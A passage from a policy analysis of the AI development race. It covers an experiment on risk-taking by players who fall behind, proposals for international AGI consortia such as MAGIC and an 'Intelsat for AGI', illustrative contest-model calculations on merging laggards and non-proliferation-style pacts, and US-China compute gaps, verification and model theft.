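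The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. Anyone who won or tied after making unsafe choices could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The probability of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The results supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of players' willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants and exclude the first round.

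The strongest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. In the simpler regressions, the odds that a player chose unsafe development more than doubled if the opponent had just done so (calculated from the published coefficients). Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, which gave the paper its title, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

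In the regression that best supports the paper's title, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance (p = 0.113) when the researchers left out each player's first-round choice. After a player's own unsafe choice, players who were further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose unsafe development again. In the regressions that do not separate these situations, players who were ahead also made slightly more unsafe choices, but the difference was not significant.

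Unsafe choices put players ahead, so people who habitually take risks tend to lead. This can hide any tendency for others to take risks when they fall behind. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not show what caused what. Randomly giving one player in each pair a head start would be a better test.

If falling behind does make people less careful, equal access could remove one motive for cutting corners. This would support the cases in which levelling improves safety, such as the one with a capable, hostile laggard in Stafford and colleagues' work. But the participants risked only their own earnings, while an AI disaster would also hurt the other side. They could not buy compute or invest in making a fast system safer. And levelling would not stop people from copying an opponent's unsafe choices, which was the stronger pattern in the data. Two equal developers could still follow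 each other into unsafe development once either started.

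## Whether an international consortium ends the contest or adds a contestant

Developers that work on the same project no longer have to race each other. A joint project can therefore end the rivalry among its members, whereas discounted or allotted compute only changes the conditions under which they compete. But if a serious rival stays outside, the project has to compete with it, and may do so more effectively than its members could alone.

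### The proposals

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the most restrictive proposal. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other training runs above a certain size, tentatively 10²⁴ calculations, and would share benefits such as new medicines. *Taking control* (2023) combines the same consortium with a global cap on compute, so that its researchers could work on safety without racing. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether governments would agree to the ban.

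A "CERN for AI" would restrict its members much less if it were run like CERN. CERN's member states pay roughly in proportion to national income, share its particle accelerators and publish the results, and any of them may build its own accelerator. An AI laboratory run this way would share compute and findings without stopping anyone from developing AI alone. In Gan's model, sharing findings removes the reward for a head start only if every frontier developer does it. Users of the EU's planned gigafactories would share machines but could keep their findings private.

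The research organisation Forethought doubts that CERN is the right precedent, because people would probably use AGI mainly for commerce rather than science. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that a better model is Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The United States would found it with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and votes, and the other founders together would hold 15%. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

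*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposes a much looser arrangement. The United States and other democracies would make it easier to invest in each other's data centres, secure supplies of chips and minerals, and do safety research together. They would not pool their compute, and their companies would keep competing. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI in a public-private partnership, alongside an international inspection agency and a non-proliferation treaty.

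In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a consortium without the United States or China. Mid-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", would pool compute, data and researchers to build frontier models together. Members would share findings, and their rights to use the models could depend on how much they contributed.

| Proposal | Members | What they share | May members develop frontier AI alone? |
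|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Open to all states | Benefits, and some research after vetting | No |
| CERN-style laboratory | States that pay | Compute and published findings | Yes |
| Intelsat for AGI | United States and eight allies, then others | Compute, equity and votes | No |
| Compute Coalition | United States and other democracies | Supply chains, investment rules, safety research | Yes |
| Bridge-power partnership | Mid-sized economies | Compute, data, findings, licences | The plan does not forbid it |

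All five are only proposals. The Compute Coalition is closest to existing policy, because the Trump administration's Pax Silica initiative already brings allies together to secure the AI supply chain. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) described a joint statement by 20 countries and the EU on controlling frontier models as "just a call to action". Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for like-minded countries to form coalitions that build AI as well as govern it.

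Middle powers could also influence the race without building a competitor of their own. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an argument by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who suggest that these countries open their combined markets only to AI companies that meet agreed safety requirements, including tests before release.

### When the laggards merge

The calculations from here on are illustrative, not published results. Suppose one leader pays 1 for a unit of compute, two laggards each pay 4, and r = 1. The earlier formula for several rivals then gives a total of about 0.222 units of compute. If the laggards merge and still pay 4, the total falls to 0.2 units because they no longer compete with each other. If merging cuts their price to 2, the total instead rises to about 0.333 units.

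| Laggards | Leader buys | Laggards buy together | Total compute | Leader's chance of winning | Laggards' combined expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, each paying 4 | 0.173 | 0.049 | 0.222 | 78% | 0.025 |
| Merged, paying 4 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 80% | 0.040 |
| Merged, paying 3.5 | 0.173 | 0.049 | 0.222 | 78% | 0.049 |
| Merged, paying 2 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.333 | 67% | 0.111 |

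At a price of 3.5, the merger changes neither total compute nor the leader's purchase. The merger therefore speeds up the leader if it cuts the laggards' costs by more than an eighth. Adding members does not raise the required saving much. If ten laggards that each paid 4 merged, the break-even price would be 3.1, and it would stay above 3 however many joined.

The laggards gain from merging even if it saves them nothing, so their willingness to join does not show whether the consortium would calm or intensify the race. A badly run consortium would calm the race most. If bureaucracy raised the members' price to 5, total compute would fall to 0.167 units.

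How much pooling would save is uncertain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the upfront cost of an AI data centre, and that their price is similar around the world. Construction times differ more between countries, at about 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany. Pooled money would not shorten the wait for a German grid connection, though a consortium could build in a faster country.

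The larger saving would come from training one model instead of several. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025. They also note that this cost does not depend on how many people use the model, so members can share a finished model without using it up.

Such sharing reduces what members can win from each other, but it can intensify the race with outsiders by increasing what members stand to win together. In the table, the prize is worth 1 to the merged laggards as a group. If each member could use the winning model fully, the prize might be worth 1 to each, or 2 in total. The project would then buy as much compute at a price of 4 as it otherwise would at a price of 2, and total compute would rise to 0.333 units without any saving. A joint prize of 1.14 would be enough to cancel the merger's calming effect.

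The Airbus consortium, which Abecassis and colleagues cite as a precedent, added a contestant. French and German manufacturers formed it in 1970 to compete with the larger American planemakers, and it became Boeing's main rival.

A coalition that includes the leader has a different effect. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to gain ground on China without speeding up AI construction overall. If allied help lowered the leader's price by 10% while its rival still paid 4, the leader would buy 4% more compute and the rival 6% less. Total compute would rise by 2%, which is close to the outcome they want.

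### When every serious rival joins

If a project includes all the contenders, it wins no matter how much it spends. The Tullock model then predicts that the project will buy almost no compute, because in the model the prize already exists. A real project would still have to build the system, so its members would have to decide how fast to go.

The proposals give opposite answers. MAGIC would first build provably safe models that match existing ones, then expand their capabilities slowly, stopping whenever it could not prove that they were safe. Forethought's project would do training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to get far enough ahead of competitors to slow down at critical moments. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. The proposals differ partly because MAGIC assumes a worldwide ban, while Forethought expects that China might stay outside.

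Gan's calibration suggests that the last rival to join a consortium matters most. With three equal developers, each would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the danger by at least 8.3%. Merging the three into two lowers that threshold to 5.0%, and merging those two into one lowers it to 0.25%, because a sole developer's only reason not to wait is impatience. This assumes that a merged project acts like a single developer.

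The treaty in Forethought's plan would end the contest to build AGI first, but members could still disagree about the pace or compete for control. Major decisions such as releasing a model would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could settle most other matters alone. Half the data centres would be on American soil, so leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in case the United States tried to take over the project.

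### Paying a laggard to stop

A leader could also offer a laggard something in return for leaving the race. Stafford and Trager's pacts, as Jensen and colleagues describe them, follow the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons can get help with civilian nuclear technology. The contest model can illustrate why the gap between the two sides should be neither too small nor too large:

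| Cost ratio (k) | What the laggard expects to gain by racing | What the race costs the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.198 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

The leader loses more from the race than the laggard expects to gain, whatever the gap between them. So if the leader could pay the laggard in money and trust it to stop racing, both would always gain from a deal. But sharing technology instead also helps the laggard race if it later breaks the agreement.

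When the gap is small, the leader has to offer a nearly level rival technology worth a fifth of the prize, which the rival could use to overtake it. At k = 4, a package worth 4% of the prize may be enough, and the leader can keep its best technology. But the laggard must still gain more from the pact than from racing with the new technology. If the technology lowered the laggard's cost from 4 to 3, its expected gain from racing would rise from 4% of the prize to 6.3%.

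When the gap is very large, the laggard hardly threatens the leader. At k = 100, the leader loses only 2% of the prize by racing. It would refuse a pact if it would probably lose more than that through inspections and leaked secrets.

Forethought's plan reduces the risk by rewarding countries mostly with access. Countries that stop training frontier models would be "in good standing", even if they did not join the project. They could use the project's models cheaply under restrictions, trade in AI products and receive part of a 10% share of the equity. Half of that share would be divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population.

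If every country took part, China would receive about 0.9% of the equity. Assuming the project's equity is worth as much as the prize, this is less than the 4% a laggard can expect from racing at k = 4, and it would be enough only if k were almost 10. The other benefits, or the threat of losing AI-related trade, would have to make up the difference. The Netherlands and Japan could demand much more than their compute alone would justify, because they could withhold equipment that American chip suppliers need.

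### The gap between the United States and China

Estimates of the American lead in compute vary widely because they measure different things. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in 2025 and 14% were in China, a ratio of about five to one. Abecassis and colleagues estimate compute equivalent to 1,079,000 H100 chips for the United States in October 2025, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries combined. The blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates a tenfold American lead in total computing power.

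The two countries' purchases of new chips could change this ratio quickly. The post cites projections for 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. In these projections, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China if there is no smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if the United States allows exports of advanced chips. Chinese factories cannot yet make up the shortfall. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect China to produce only 1–2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026.

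With r = 1, three rivals paying prices of 1, 3.7 and 4.2 for compute would hold it in the proportions that Abecassis and colleagues give for the United States, China and the rest of the G7. The merger example, with prices of 1, 4 and 4, is therefore fairly close to their situation. The comparison is rough because much of the compute serves customers, and Chinese developers cannot buy as many chips as they want at any price.

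Export policy could level the contest between the United States and China more than most of these consortia would. In the two-rival model, lowering k from 10 to 2 makes the leader buy more than two and a half times as much compute. A competing bridge-power project would also depend on American policy, because it would need to import American chips.

The lead is also shorter in practice than the compute figures suggest. According to the blog post, ten times as much compute is worth about one to two years. But the best open models, many of them Chinese, lag by only four months.

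### Secret projects and stolen models

An agreement between the two countries would need a way to detect secret training. Under Hausenloy and colleagues' plan, cloud companies would block large training runs and member states would check each other's enforcement. Later, members would track AI chips and restrict sales to countries that did not comply. The blog post also supports location tags on chips, which would help stop smuggling and monitor a future pause.

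The size limit largely determines how hard this would be. A country could exceed MAGIC's suggested limit of 10²⁴ calculations by running about 1,000 H100 chips for a month. Those chips would be less than half a percent of the Chinese total reported by Abecassis and colleagues, and would need about 1.4 megawatts of power. Training the Indian model EKA-1 took roughly 10²⁴ calculations. A higher limit would be easier to enforce, because a secret project would need a much larger data centre to exceed it, but it would let countries build more capable systems outside the consortium. Hausenloy and colleagues expect to lower the limit as training methods improve, which would make secret projects easier to hide.

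Inspectors would also have to be acceptable to both sides. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, suggests that middle powers could act as neutral parties in checking agreements. A country that builds its own frontier model with a bridge-power project might find it harder to play that role.

Theft could let a rival catch up without a large data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe five levels of security, of which only the highest would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and they do not expect a quick fix. A single project could concentrate its defences, but Forethought warns that involving more countries might make secrets harder to keep. Forethought's plan would therefore encrypt the finished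 model and divide it among the founders, so that using it would require the consent of two thirds of them.

Poor verification can also be dangerous when nobody is cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal for states to deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage or attack the data centres involved. They fear that a state might wrongly conclude that a rival was training a forbidden system and fire missiles at the site.

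### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that democracies should stay clearly ahead because a tight race would push them to cut corners on safety. Forethought considers it extremely valuable to be able to pause, even for a few months at a time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model supports this reasoning, since the leader in it uses its lead to improve safety. But a lead only makes caution easier, and a government that expects a permanent advantage from finishing first may use its lead to finish sooner.

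Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that trying to get ahead can make a rival start racing. They use a table of payoffs for two states. In the version they attribute to supporters of racing, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state is therefore better off racing, whatever the other does.

They lower the payoff when both race to 1, because racing makes catastrophes more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get far enough ahead to dominate the loser, who could steal the winner's models or sabotage its data centres. Racing alone is then no better than both sides holding back.

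Racing still does at least as well as holding back if the rival's choice is fixed. Both options give 3 against a restrained rival, while racing gives 1 instead of 0 against a racing one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case therefore depends on a state's choice influencing its rival's. Suppose the rival would race with a probability of 40% if the state held back. Holding back is then worth 1.8 on average, and racing is worth less than that if it would raise the probability above 60%. They stress that the payoffs show only a ranking, so these percentages illustrate the argument and do not describe China.

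The evidence on China's intentions is limited. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither public statements nor investment data showed that China was racing to AGI. The blog post similarly describes a Chinese strategy of following one or two years behind in models while trying to lead in applications such as robots and drones. Both assessments predate the steep rise in AI spending in 2026.

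The post also rejects as too convoluted the argument that too large an American lead would alarm China into giving chipmaking a higher priority. The timing of Chinese subsidies does not settle whether that argument is right. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that China has put more than $150 billion into its chip and AI supply chain since 2014, eight years before the American export controls of 2022. But it added a package worth up to $47.5 billion in 2024, after the controls began.

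Forethought proposes to make the lead less threatening with a promise to countries in good standing that the project will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The founders' kill switches would help enforce that promise. China could join the project later, but it would not control any of the switches because it would not be a founder.
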